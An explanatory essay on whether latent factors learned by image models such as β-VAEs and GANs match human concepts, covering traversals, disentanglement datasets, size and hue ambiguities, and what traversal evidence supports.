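# Latent factors that can be read from images but do not match human concepts: what interpretability claims about them support

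## What is a latent factor, and how is one read from images?

A latent factor is one coordinate, or one direction, in the list of numbers that a machine-learning model uses internally to represent an image. In some models, changing a single number and redrawing the picture reliably alters one visible feature, such as the size of an object or the color of a wall. Researchers then tend to label that number with a word, such as "size", and later readers often see the label without the pictures.

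Latent factors, also called axes, interest people who study the inside of trained models because many of them arise without instruction. A model trained only on images, with no list of properties to look for, can still develop a coordinate that tracks size. Deciding whether such a coordinate should be called a factor is harder than it looks from the pictures, and it helps to know first where the coordinate's values come from.

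### Encoder, decoder and code

The simplest model with a code of this kind is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image's pixels into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into pixels. Training adjusts both networks until the decoder's output resembles the original image. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, while the code in many of the experiments below has ten, so the encoder has to drop most of the detail and keep whatever most helps the decoder reconstruct the image.

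In a plain autoencoder, two nearby codes may decode into unrelated pictures. To address this, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling proposed the variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code, instead of a single value. During training, the decoder receives a value drawn at random from the bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh noise. Because the decoder gets a different code each time for the same picture, training favours codes whose neighbours decode into similar pictures.

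### The β-VAE objective

Training a VAE maximises a score with two parts. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, put an adjustable weight β on one of them, which gives, for an image x and a code z:

L = E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

q(z | x) is the encoder's output for the image, the set of bell curves just described, and p(x | z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the image given a code. E averages over codes drawn from q. The prior, p(z), is a fixed reference distribution in which each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

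The reconstruction term, E[log p(x | z)], is higher when the decoder can reproduce the image pixel by pixel from the code. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) compares the encoder's output for this image with the prior. It is subtracted, so the objective favors codes that carry little information about the image. For one coordinate with mean μ and spread σ, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If a coordinate has mean 0 and spread 1 for every image, its KL term is zero and it carries no information about the image. A coordinate with mean 2 and spread 0.1 has a KL term of about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). At β = 1, the ordinary VAE, that coordinate improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than 3.8 nats. At β = 4, it must raise the reconstruction term by more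 than 15 nats.

β therefore sets how heavily the model is penalized for storing information in its code. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, show the effect on images of a single blob that varies only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two positions over four coordinates, and at certain points a tiny change in the code moved the blob far across the image. With β = 150, the model used two coordinates, and small changes in the code moved the blob by small amounts.

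Why should a higher price tidy the code? Part of the answer is algebra. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, split the KL term, averaged over all images, into a sum:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, or how much can be learned about the image from its code. The other piece measures how far the distribution of codes across the whole dataset is from the prior, whose coordinates are independent of each other. Raising β penalises both pieces, which pushes the coordinates towards statistical independence but also makes the reconstructed images blurrier, because the code carries less information about the image. Kim and Mnih's model, FactorVAE, leaves β at 1 and adds a separate penalty for dependence between coordinates, to encourage independence with less blur.

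But independence alone does not make a coordinate follow any particular property of the data. Burgess and colleagues hypothesize that coordinates come to follow generative factors, the properties that someone varied when making the data, because these factors differ in how much they help reconstruction. On this account, the encoder benefits from storing some factors more precisely than others, and because it can only set precision separately for each coordinate, it does better by giving each factor its own. This explanation is plausible but not settled. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) still describes the rationale for the β weight as "not entirely clear".

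### Disentanglement as an aim

Before either objective was proposed, Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent argued in *Representation Learning* (2012) that a good representation should disentangle the factors of variation in the data. They reasoned that explanatory factors tend to change independently, and that only a few change at a time from one real-world input to the next. For example, when a camera pans across a room, the viewpoint changes but the lamp stays on. Higgins and colleagues, and Kim and Mnih, both use an informal definition that grew out of this argument, in which a representation is disentangled if each coordinate responds to one generative factor and hardly at all to the others.

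That definition does not mention people. In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) state the usual hope that the independent factors will match human concepts. Higgins and colleagues found such a match very common in their experiments, but say it is "not guaranteed".

Two systems made the idea popular. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) builds on the generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network tries to tell these images from real ones. InfoGAN also maximises the mutual information between a few of the random numbers and the image, so that those few visibly affect the image. Chen and colleagues report that it separated pose from lighting in rendered images and found hair style, glasses and emotion in photographs of celebrities. β-VAE followed in 2017. When Higgins and colleagues compared the two, they found overlapping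 but not identical sets of factors. Both models learned the width of chairs, but only β-VAE separated the style of the legs. InfoGAN sometimes isolated sunglasses, which β-VAE did not isolate as precisely. The factors a model finds therefore depend on the method as well as on the images.

Both systems are outdated as image generators, but researchers still train and study axes of this kind. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) includes tests of ten-number codes learnt without labels, with β varied from 1 to 16 and ten random seeds. Flow matching is a way of training generators that gradually turn noise into images. In *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, Batra and Sukhatme (2025) give a robot's controller a disentangled code of the camera image. If the lighting or an object's colour changes, the system can return the affected coordinates to values familiar from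 training before the controller acts on them. The same questions about names also arise for large vision models. There, the axes come from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

### Two datasets with known factors

To check whether an axis follows a generative factor, researchers need images whose factors are known. Ordinary photographs do not come with this information, so researchers render their own images. Two rendered datasets have become standard.

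*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains images of a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, varying in size, rotation and position. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues call it a "unit test", a programmer's term for a small check of one component. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), made for Kim and Mnih's experiments, contains rendered colour images of a solid object in a simple room.

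| Dataset | Generative factors (number of values) | Images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape (3), scale (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 |
| 3D Shapes | floor hue (10), wall hue (10), object hue (10), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) | 480,000 |

Every combination occurs exactly once, so the number of images in each case is the product of the numbers in brackets. This also makes the factors independent by construction, so an object's size does not help predict its colour. Kim and Mnih concede that a definition built on independent factors suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. In these datasets, unlike in a collection of photographs, people chose and named the factors before any model processed the images, so an axis that follows a factor already has a name.

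dSprites also allows a look at what a code stores first. Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors through a noisy channel and let the channel's capacity rise from 0.5 to 25 nats in the course of training. At 3.1 nats the redrawn images showed only where the sprite was. Its size had appeared by 7.3 nats, its shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. Position comes first because a sprite drawn a few pixels off spoils a pixel-by-pixel match. A person asked to describe the picture would presumably begin by mentioning that it shows a heart.

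When a model is heavily penalised for encoding information, it may not assign an axis to a factor that changes few pixels. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) mentions β-VAEs, trained with β = 4, that did not capture a cube's rotation and reconstructed the cube as a cylinder of the right colour and position.

### Making a traversal

A traversal is a row of images decoded while one latent factor changes in steps and the others stay fixed. For example, suppose a β-VAE with ten coordinates is trained on 3D Shapes, and the traversal uses one scene from that dataset, a medium-sized red cube on a yellow floor with a green wall behind it. The steps below follow the description by Burgess and colleagues.

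1. Run the encoder on the scene and note the ten means. They are the code of this scene.
2. Choose one coordinate, for example the fourth.
3. Replace its value by −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and leave the other nine values as they were. This gives seven codes.
4. Run the decoder on each of the seven codes and set the pictures side by side.
5. Return to the original code and do the same for the next coordinate, until there are ten rows.

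The range runs from −3 to 3 because the prior has a standard deviation of 1, which puts nearly all values of a coordinate within that range. The decoder generates every picture in a row, so some may show things that are not in the dataset. For example, Higgins and colleagues generated an armchair on the round base of an office chair, though their training images contained no such chair.

Suppose that in the fourth row the cube grows from left to right while the room stays the same. The researcher labels this row "object size". In another row the wall changes from green through blue to purple, and the researcher labels it "background hue". A few rows look the same from end to end, which is expected with ten coordinates and only six factors. An unused coordinate has a KL divergence near zero, so Kim and Mnih sort their rows by KL divergence to separate the used coordinates from the unused ones.

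The researcher has compared pictures and looked for a word that fits the difference, to use as the factor's label. The researcher could also leave out the word and point to the row of images. We can call this reading by image reference, which means saying what a factor does by pointing to images that show it. Kim and Mnih note that for images without recorded factors, such as photographs of faces, inspecting traversals is the only way to assess disentanglement.

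With a rendered dataset, the researcher can also work in the opposite direction, by feeding images with known factors to the encoder and plotting each coordinate against those factors. Higgins and colleagues did this for dSprites. They labelled the five coordinates that carried information in their β-VAE as vertical position, horizontal position, scale, rotation, and rotation. Two coordinates share the rotation label because they encode the angle together, apparently as its sine and cosine, so the label is accurate for the pair but not for either coordinate alone.

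### Five claims in one label

Whoever writes "object size" beside a row of pictures may be making as many as five claims:

1. The axis changes this property. Raising the number makes the object larger, in other scenes as well as in the one on display.
2. The axis changes nothing else.
3. People who look at the pictures agree on what changes.
4. The axis matches a concept these people have, meaning a category or property that they recognise, reason with and usually have a word for. The match has to be close enough for "size" to keep its ordinary meaning.
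5. A model uses the axis, so that something it produces or decides depends on the number.

A single latent axis can mix several of the factors used to generate the images. In their best runs on 3D Shapes, Kim and Mnih found that both β-VAE and FactorVAE captured the factors, but across many random seeds (a seed fixes the random start of a training run), both models struggled to separate shape from scale. An axis labelled "object size" might therefore also make cubes rounder, and the label would mislead by omitting the change in shape. In *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024), some FactorVAE axes changed several generative factors at once on Isaac3D, another rendered dataset.

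Viewers can also agree on a label but understand it differently. A 3D Shapes picture contains a wall, a floor and some sky. Two people could both accept "background hue" as the label for the same row of images, but only one of them might expect the floor's hue to change too. Kim and Mnih reject human inspection of traversals as a way to compare methods, partly because they find it too subjective.

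People may also agree on what they see and still have no concept for it. One axis in the celebrity photographs of Higgins and colleagues runs from an elderly man to a younger woman, and they call it "age/gender". Anyone can see the change, but people reason about age and gender separately, so the name has to combine two concepts. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, and observes that the features from disentanglement training are "not necessarily aligned with human semantics". By this broad definition, the phrase "from elderly man to younger woman" might itself count as a concept, which suggests that a test of concept alignment should require more than a description in words.

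A β-VAE's decoder trivially uses every axis that alters its pictures, so the claim that an axis is used is more informative when another system reads the code. Even if the code in Batra and Sukhatme's robot has an axis for the colour of a cube, the arm's movement may not depend on it. To find out, one has to change the value on that axis and see whether the arm moves differently.

Each of the five claims needs its own evidence. The following sections test them one by one, starting with axes that visibly control a property but match no concept that people name.

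## How can an axis control a visible property without matching a concept people name?

A β-VAE is not rewarded for matching people's vocabulary, because no term in its training objective compares an axis with a word. People use words for purposes that the objective doesn't measure, such as asking for the larger box. An axis and a word may therefore divide the same images differently, even when every viewer can see what the axis changes.

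In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) describe two observers of one image, a model and a person. Generative factors in the world cause the image, which the model turns into latent factors and the person turns into concepts they can name. Neither the latent factors nor the concepts have to match the generative factors. A colour-blind viewer, for example, cannot separate certain wavelengths that helped to cause the image. Few people understand the biology that makes an apple look ripe, although nearly everyone sees that it is red. So an axis can follow a generative factor exactly without matching the viewer's concept. Marconato and colleagues call a factor aligned with a concept if the concept's name keeps its meaning when applied to the factor. Among other things, this requires the factor to move in one direction as the property increases.

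Training a model's axes to be independent can make them match human concepts less closely. Schwalbe points out that disentanglement methods are designed to find independent factors of variation, whereas the factors people perceive often depend on one another. For example, someone who knows how metal behaves expects its colour to change when its temperature does. Marconato and colleagues argue that this person would not call a factor "temperature" if changing it did not affect the colour factor.

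### Five kinds of mismatch

An axis can be narrower or broader than a concept people name. Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, imagines videos of a room lit by the sun and electric lamps. Whitney argues that it is better to represent the two light sources separately because they vary independently. Each axis would then be narrower than the everyday phrase "how light the room is", which covers both sources. If the lamps in the videos always came on at dusk, a model might store both sources on one axis, which would be broader than "lamplight".

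An axis can also mix two concepts. Marconato and colleagues mention a factor that blends colour with shape, so that a red cube might turn orange and rounder as the value on the axis increases. A viewer sees both changes but has no single concept for them. Some mixtures are still understandable. If two axes encode an object's position in a rotated coordinate system, neither is "horizontal position", but people can understand the pair as position. An axis for nose shape and sky colour would be much harder to understand. Marconato and colleagues consider it a psychological question which concepts can share a group of axes, and suggest user studies to answer it.

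Sometimes an axis matches a named concept over only part of that concept's range. A heated iron bar starts to glow visibly at around 500 °C, then changes from dull red through orange towards white. In photographs of such bars, an axis that follows the glow could reasonably be labelled "temperature" at its upper end. Between 20 and 400 °C the bar looks the same, so the axis value stays constant while the temperature changes by hundreds of degrees.

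An axis can also control a visible property whose meaning depends on context. An axis that turns fruit from green to red tracks ripeness in pictures of strawberries. If the pictures also include green apples, the same value may belong to an unripe strawberry and a ripe apple. The axis still changes the pixels in the same way, but "ripeness" is no longer a correct reading of it.

Finally, people may see a change clearly but have no word for it. *The Structure of Integral Dimensions* (Jones and Goldstone, 2013) describes experiments from 2001 in which Goldstone and Steyvers taught people to sort computer-made blends of faces. Participants could learn to use a direction of change among the blends, even though English has no ordinary word for the difference between two strangers' faces. People who have learned such a direction can recognise it and sort by it, so lacking a word for it does not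 prove that they lack the concept. Without a word for the axis, a researcher has to explain it to others with pictures.

### Size and distance

"Object size" seems to be a safe label for an axis that makes a cube larger in the picture. However, the height of an object in a picture depends on two things. For a simple camera,

h = f · S / d

where h is the height in the picture, S is the object's true height, d is its distance from the camera and f is a constant of the camera, here 64 pixels. A 5 cm cube at a distance of 40 cm is 8 pixels tall, since 64 × 5 / 40 = 8. Doubling the cube to 10 cm makes it 16 pixels tall. Leaving the cube at 5 cm and halving the distance to 20 cm also makes it 16 pixels tall.

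On a blank background with even lighting, a small object nearby and a proportionally larger one farther away produce identical pictures, including the perspective, because enlarging an object and its distance by the same factor leaves every line of sight unchanged. The encoder receives only pixels, so it produces the same code for both, and a traversal cannot distinguish "larger" from "nearer". More pictures of this kind do not help. An object's height in the picture, h, satisfies log h = log f + log S − log d, where f is the focal length, S is the object's size and d is its distance, and the pictures determine only the difference between log S and log d. The same ambiguity applies to the white shapes in dSprites. An axis that follows their scale might show a square growing or a square approaching, and the only label the images fully support is "size in the picture".

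A visible floor lets a viewer, and in principle a network, tell whether the cube has grown or moved closer. Suppose the same camera looks straight ahead from 7.5 cm above a table, which serves as the floor. The cube's base then appears 64 × 7.5 / d pixels below the horizon, where d is its distance in centimeters. At 40 cm, that is 12 pixels. The base stays there if the cube grows, but moves down to 24 pixels below the horizon if the cube approaches to 20 cm.

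The 3D Shapes dataset varies the object's scale but not its distance from the camera. The object's actual size and its size in the picture therefore always change together, so training gives no basis for the axis to track one rather than the other. Testing which one it tracks requires rendering the object at other distances and running the encoder on the new images.

In ordinary use, "size" means the size of the object itself. People do not say that a car grows as it drives towards them. They use the road, familiar objects and their own movement to separate size from distance, so their concept of size does not change with the picture. A robot whose gripper opens to 7 cm can pick up a 5 cm cube but not a 10 cm cube, even if the two look the same in an image. If its designer reads a value on the axis as true size, the gripper may fail on the larger cube.

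Even an axis that tracked true size perfectly would not match the word "big", because "big" compares a thing with others of its kind. If mice average 9 cm in length and vary by about 1 cm, while elephants average 280 cm in height and vary by about 30 cm (invented figures), then a 12 cm mouse is above average by three times the usual variation, and a 200 cm elephant is below average by nearly three times. People would call the mouse big and the elephant small, but an axis for size in centimetres would give the elephant the higher value.

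A β-VAE's objective pulls an axis's values towards an average of 0 and a spread of 1 across the training images, so a value of 2 means large relative to those images. This comparison is the same for every object, whereas a speaker changes the comparison from one noun to the next.

### Hue and colour words

Hues form a circle, from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. An axis is a line, so no single axis can follow the whole circle smoothly and give each hue its own value.

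To see why, let a(h) be the axis value at hue h, measured in degrees, and suppose that small changes in hue make only small changes in the value. Now compare each hue with the one opposite:

g(h) = a(h) − a(h + 180°)

Moving halfway round the circle swaps the two terms, so g changes sign. Since g has no jumps, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point, two opposite hues have the same value on the axis.

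A model can represent the circle of hues on a single axis by breaking the circle at some point. The axis might begin at red, run through green and blue, and end at a slightly purplish red, which puts two nearly identical colours at opposite ends. Alternatively, the model can use two coordinates, as Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE did for rotation in dSprites, but then neither coordinate alone is hue. The label "hue" is more accurate for an axis if the traversal covers only part of the circle, as when a wall changes from green through blue to purple.

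Colour words divide the hue circle into categories. If the ten wall hues of 3D Shapes are evenly spaced, they lie 36 degrees apart, and most English speakers would probably call two or even three neighbouring hues "green", so moving along the axis can change the hue without changing its name. The categories also vary between languages. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and some languages have one word that covers both green and blue. A researcher who says that an axis "turns the wall from green to blue" may be describing a change of category in one language and a change of shade in another.

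How people group colours also depends on which colours they are shown. In *Ensemble coding of color in a pile-sort task*, Lindsey and Brown asked people to sort coloured samples into piles on a screen. When 44 people sorted 25 colours that varied smoothly in hue at roughly constant lightness, their piles often resembled the basic colour categories proposed by Brent Berlin and Paul Kay. That palette included good examples of each category. When 73 people sorted a different palette, the result was quite different. This is a reason not to treat even one language's colour categories as a fixed set of bins into which an axis value falls.

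People also may not attend to hue by itself. Psychologists call two dimensions separable if people can easily judge one and ignore the other, as with size and colour, and integral if people mostly process them as a whole. Hue, saturation (how vivid a colour is) and brightness are the standard integral example. Wendell Garner, who did much of the early work, wrote in 1974 that integral dimensions "are not really perceived as dimensions at all" (quoted in Jones and Goldstone). Jones and Goldstone add that people can split colour into its dimensions only imperfectly and with effort.

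Whether dimensions are separable or integral affects how similar two colours seem. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, found that the probability of carrying a learned response over from one stimulus to another falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them. The usual model measures that distance by adding the differences along each dimension if the dimensions are separable, and by taking the straight-line distance if they are integral.

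Suppose two colours differ by 0.6 units in saturation and 0.8 in brightness. The differences add up to a distance of 1.4, while the straight-line distance is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. If generalization is e to the power of minus the distance, people should carry a response over from one colour to the other about 25% of the time under the summed distance and 37% under the straight-line distance. Rotating the axes does not change the straight-line distance. A model could therefore have two colour axes that each mix saturation with brightness, and judgments of overall similarity would not reveal that these axes are rotated from the named ones.

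Integrality makes it easy to mislabel an axis as "hue". Image software often describes a colour by hue, saturation and "value", a brightness measure based on the strongest of the red, green and blue channels. On a standard screen, pure yellow and pure blue have the same saturation and the same value. But they differ greatly in luminance, which weights light by the eye's sensitivity: yellow has about 93% of the luminance of white, and blue about 7%. An axis that moves a wall from pure yellow to pure blue at constant "value" therefore cuts its luminance by a factor of about thirteen. A viewer who takes in the colour as a whole may accept the label "hue" without noticing that the wall also got much darker.

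This argument has a limit. *Processing Integral Dimensions* defends the traditional view that people process these dimensions as wholes and only occasionally analyse them, but it also maintains that hue, saturation and brightness are true psychological dimensions. People can also learn to separate such dimensions. In Goldstone and Steyvers's experiments, participants learned to divide 16 stimuli, either morphed faces or colours that varied in brightness and saturation, into two categories, and then had to divide the same stimuli along a new boundary. They did better when the new boundary was at 90 degrees to the old one than when it was at 45 degrees, which suggests that they had learned both the dimension that mattered in training and the one that had been irrelevant.

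Jones and Goldstone asked what determines that second dimension. In the original experiments, it was both perpendicular to the first and statistically uncorrelated with it, so they arranged the stimuli to make the perpendicular and uncorrelated dimensions differ. The results favoured the perpendicular dimension in all three experiments. They conclude that people's colour space has more internal structure than its holistic appearance suggests. This matters for labelling axes because people can learn to see an axis they do not at first attend to, but the second dimension they learn need not be the statistically independent one that disentanglement training favours.

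### Whose concept?

Marconato and colleagues object to the simplification, made here so far, that a word names the same concept for everyone. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that lines an organ), which means nothing to most patients. Names taken from an annotated image dataset may also mean something different to the person who later reads the explanation.

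Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how large such differences are for common words. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half about animals and half about politicians. Each participant in the animal group saw one target, such as a finch, and chose which animal in each of 36 pairs was more similar to it. Every question appeared twice, and participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. Carelessness alone therefore does not explain why two randomly chosen participants agreed only about half the time.

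Marti and colleagues then grouped participants with similar patterns of answers. Their statistical method estimates the number of groups from the answers, with a bias toward fewer groups. It found 5 to 13 groups per animal and 9 to 19 per politician. Allowing for groups missing from the sample, they estimate that at least ten to thirty variants of meaning exist even for common nouns. The chance that two random people share a variant ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals, depending on the word. Participants were mostly unaware of this, and guessed that about two-thirds of others would answer as they did over most of the range of actual agreement.

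A second experiment with 1,000 people replaced the comparisons with yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and produced similar numbers of groups. This agreement between two different tasks makes the result less likely to be a quirk of one questionnaire.

These figures may not apply to "size" or "hue", because Marti and colleagues did not test words for visible properties like these. Similarity judgments also depend on what people choose to compare. Two participants might have the same concept of a finch and still disagree over whether a chicken or an eagle is more like it, because one thinks of flight and the other of diet. Marti and colleagues acknowledge this, but maintain that stable differences in answers still point to some underlying difference. Their examples suggest that agreement may be better for plain physical properties. Most participants agreed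 that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. "The cube gets larger" seems more like the judgment about feathers than the one about grace.

The finding is a bigger problem for labels such as "attractive", "professional" or "friendly", and for nouns applied to borderline cases. Marti and colleagues cite 1973 work by William Labov, which found that people disagree about where a cup becomes a bowl as its height and width change, and that they disagree most about atypical vessels. In a traversal that widens a cup step by step, viewers would probably agree about the first and last pictures but place the boundary at different steps. "Width" would be a better label for this axis than "bowl-likeness", because viewers would not have to agree on the boundary.

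A researcher who labels an axis alone is also likely to overestimate how much others agree on what the label means. It is safer to say whose concept the label refers to, and to treat one person's label as that person's interpretation of the axis.

### Can the best factor be hard to understand?

Whitney argues that the most disentangled code for some data may be hard for people to follow, so a better model could find less natural axes. Whitney calls a representation interpretable if people can predict how a change in the image would alter the code, and vice versa. By that standard, a factor that describes the data well could still be hard to interpret. Whitney illustrates this with two invented cases and presents no data.

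In the first example, every object in a video changes hue from frame to frame, at a rate proportional to the number of letters in its Arabic name. The Arabic word for house has three letters and the word for car has five, so at ten degrees per letter, houses would shift by 30 degrees per frame and cars by 50. Whitney says that the most disentangled code would match this rule, and that people would find it less interpretable than a table of English object names and hue shifts.

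The example shows that the definition of disentanglement does not guarantee a rule that people would guess. It is weaker as a prediction about trained models. Pixels do not contain Arabic spelling, so a network trained only on the videos could at best learn a number for each kind of object, which amounts to the table that Whitney regards as easier to understand. The rule would beat the table only when a new kind of object appeared, and only if the model had learned Arabic spelling from somewhere else. People also could understand the rule from a one-sentence explanation, even though they could not work it out from the pictures.

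The second case is a factor for stock prices that combines public opinion in the news, consumer confidence and the likelihood that the US central bank will raise interest rates. Whitney suggests that this combined factor might be the best and most independent axis for predicting the price, although three separate factors would be easier to interpret.

Whether one factor should bundle several influences depends on the data. On Whitney's account of disentanglement, causes should have separate places in the code if they can be distinguished and do not always occur together. If a model's data include the news, the survey and the bank's statements, there is reason to keep the three apart. Suppose instead that the data include only the price, and that the price responds to 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c, where a, b and c are the three influences. A rise of 1 in a alone moves the price by 0.5, and so does a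 rise of 1 in both b and c. No amount of such price data can distinguish these two cases, so the data support only one factor for the sum.

The same happens with size and distance on a blank background. The pictures determine a ratio of two familiar quantities, and a single axis for that ratio is the most compact code. So Whitney's general point still holds, but the size example illustrates it better than the Arabic one because it needs no contrived world. It also shows that such a factor need not be obscure, since "size in the picture" is easy to grasp even though few people have reason to talk about it.

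The main counterargument also comes from Whitney, who writes that in domains such as vision and hearing, people are very good at inferring how the data arose and tend to use highly disentangled representations themselves. Disentangled codes should then be easy to interpret, provided the data resemble human experience. People chose the factors of the rendered datasets, such as size and hue, and these are ordinary words. If a cube always stands in the same spot, the label "object size" will mislead almost nobody who looks only at pictures of that room. The mismatch matters when somebody uses the label to predict how the axis will affect a nearer cube, a different kind of object or hues in the other half of the colour circle.

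In experiments with rendered faces, Whitney trained a model on batches of images in which only one property changed, such as the horizontal angle of the head, and forced a single coordinate to account for the change. Adjusting the resulting coordinates could redraw a face at new angles and under new lighting, much as their names suggest. But Whitney's plot for the horizontal angle suggests that the encoder had learned a kind of switch to handle the two mirror-symmetric sides of the face. People see a head turn from left to right as one continuous movement, so they would hardly expect a switch partway through.

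## What does a change in the picture prove?

A traversal is an experiment on the decoder in which only one coordinate of the code changes, so that coordinate must cause any difference between the pictures. A row in which a cube grows therefore supports the causal claim that raising the fourth coordinate makes the decoder draw a larger cube, from this starting code and between −3 and 3.

The label "object size" is broader than the evidence in the row, which does not cover photographs the model has never processed, scenes with other objects, values beyond 3, or the behaviour of any system that uses the code.

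### Does the encoder measure the property?

The researcher made the row of images by running the encoder once, on the starting image, and generating the rest with the decoder. So the row cannot show that the encoder would give a higher value to a photograph of a larger cube. Testing that requires a plot of the coordinate against known sizes, like the one Higgins and colleagues made for dSprites. The coordinate should also stay the same when only something else changes, such as the lighting.

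The encoder and decoder have to agree fairly well on the training images, because training rewards accurate reconstruction, but they can disagree on new images. Suppose a red cube fills a tenth of every training picture and a table with redness t = 0.3 fills the rest (invented figures). The average redness of the picture is then R = 0.1c + 0.27, where c is the redness of the cube. An encoder could compute c as 10R − 2.7, which is correct for every training image. If the decoder uses this number to colour only the cube, the traversal will look perfect. But if a new picture has a slightly redder table, with t = 0.4, the encoder's value for the cube rises by 0.9 even though the cube has not changed.

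Batra and Sukhatme reported a failure that may have this form. When they changed the table's colour in simulation, their robot controller's performance collapsed almost completely. They suspect that the code had not separated the table's colour from the object's, because the two colours never varied independently in training. Varying the table's colour during training reduced the problem, which fits their explanation. Plotting each coordinate against the two colours would test that explanation directly.

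A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator but no encoder. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), the first paper on the face-editing method InterFaceGAN, therefore used an extra step to edit real photographs. One option was inversion, which recovers a code that reproduces the photograph. A label based on generated faces applies to a real face only as far as the recovered code is right.

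In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) address part of the mismatch between reading and editing factors by attaching an invertible network to a hidden layer of an existing model. The network translates the layer's activations into separate factors, and its inverse translates edited factors back into activations. Because reading and editing use the same map, a factor has the same meaning in both. If the existing model is an autoencoder, however, its own encoder and decoder can still be inconsistent with each other on unfamiliar images.

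### Other scenes and other values

Changing a coordinate may enlarge the cube in one scene and do something else in another. Suppose a researcher tries five random scenes and the cube grows in all of them. If the coordinate failed to enlarge the cube in 45% of scenes, five successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. For a hundred successes in a row to be equally likely, the failure rate would have to be about 3%. This calculation requires a random sample of scenes, because a researcher who picks the clearest examples for publication has already removed the failures.

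The range matters because a generator learns to draw sensible faces only from the kinds of codes it receives in training. In a typical face GAN, a code consists of 512 numbers drawn from bell curves. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version of the 2019 paper, divides this space with a flat boundary for each attribute, such as one between faces with and without glasses. By the paper's calculation, fewer than one random code in a million lies more than 5 units from a given boundary, so the generator practically never receives codes from further out during training.

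Changes that stay inside the range can also produce artifacts. Esser and colleagues decoded points along a straight line between two codes of an ordinary autoencoder, and the pictures contained ghosting. If the codes of real images lie on a curved surface, a straight line between two of them leaves that surface. Their invertible network translates the codes into factors. A straight line through these factors corresponds to a curved path in the original code, and the points along it decoded to meaningful images.

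In a recent example, Batra and Sukhatme trained a model on demonstrations with a real robot arm and varied single coordinates from −1 to 1. Varying one coordinate moved the cube sideways, but varying several others changed the picture abruptly. For one of these, the cube was either on the table or in the gripper. Batra and Sukhatme offer two explanations. Each of the model's twenty coordinates can take only twenty values, which may be enough to produce jumps. The model also learned its code while learning to imitate the demonstrations, which may have favoured the moments that matter most for the task, before the grasp and after the lift.

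The jump affects the choice of label, because "height of the cube" would lead people to expect a value for a cube halfway up, while "cube held or not held" would not. With only seven pictures in a row, a steep but continuous change can look like a jump, so the researcher should take smaller steps and plot how much the picture changes at each one. The researcher could decide between the two explanations by training the same system with continuous coordinates and seeing whether the jumps disappear.

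### What else changes?

In face generators, changing one attribute often changes others. Shen and colleagues studied this by generating 500,000 faces and scoring them with a classifier, a network that sorts images into categories. It scored five attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. Each attribute has a direction n, at right angles to its boundary, and an edit adds a multiple of that direction to the code:

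z_edit = z + αn

where z is the original code and α is the strength of the edit. If the directions for two attributes are not at right angles, an edit to one also moves the code relative to the other's boundary. Say the direction n₁ for age and the direction n₂ for glasses, both of length 1, meet at 60 degrees, so that their product n₁·n₂ is 0.5 (the angle is invented). An age edit with α = 3 then moves the code 1.5 units towards "glasses", which may be enough to put glasses on the face.

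Shen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting from n₁ the part that lies along n₂, which gives the new direction n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂. In the example, an edit of strength 3 along the new direction no longer moves the code towards glasses, but it also moves the code somewhat less far towards old age (2.25 units).

The correction covers only attributes that someone has scored. If the age edit also lengthens the hair, and hair length is not among the five, the correction leaves that change in place. The correction also depends on the classifier. Shen and colleagues trained theirs on CelebA, a collection of labelled celebrity photographs. If older celebrities in such a collection wear glasses more often, the classifier's age score may depend partly on glasses, and the "age" direction will then have the same error.

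Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure bias in classifiers, so they took that danger seriously in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They had people rather than a classifier score the generated faces, and used the scores to find directions for attributes such as skin tone and hair length. They then generated grids of faces in which, for example, skin tone changed along one side and hair length along the other. Some correlations between attributes remained after editing, so people also annotated the edited faces. The analysis could then use the attributes viewers saw in each picture instead of the ones the researchers had intended.

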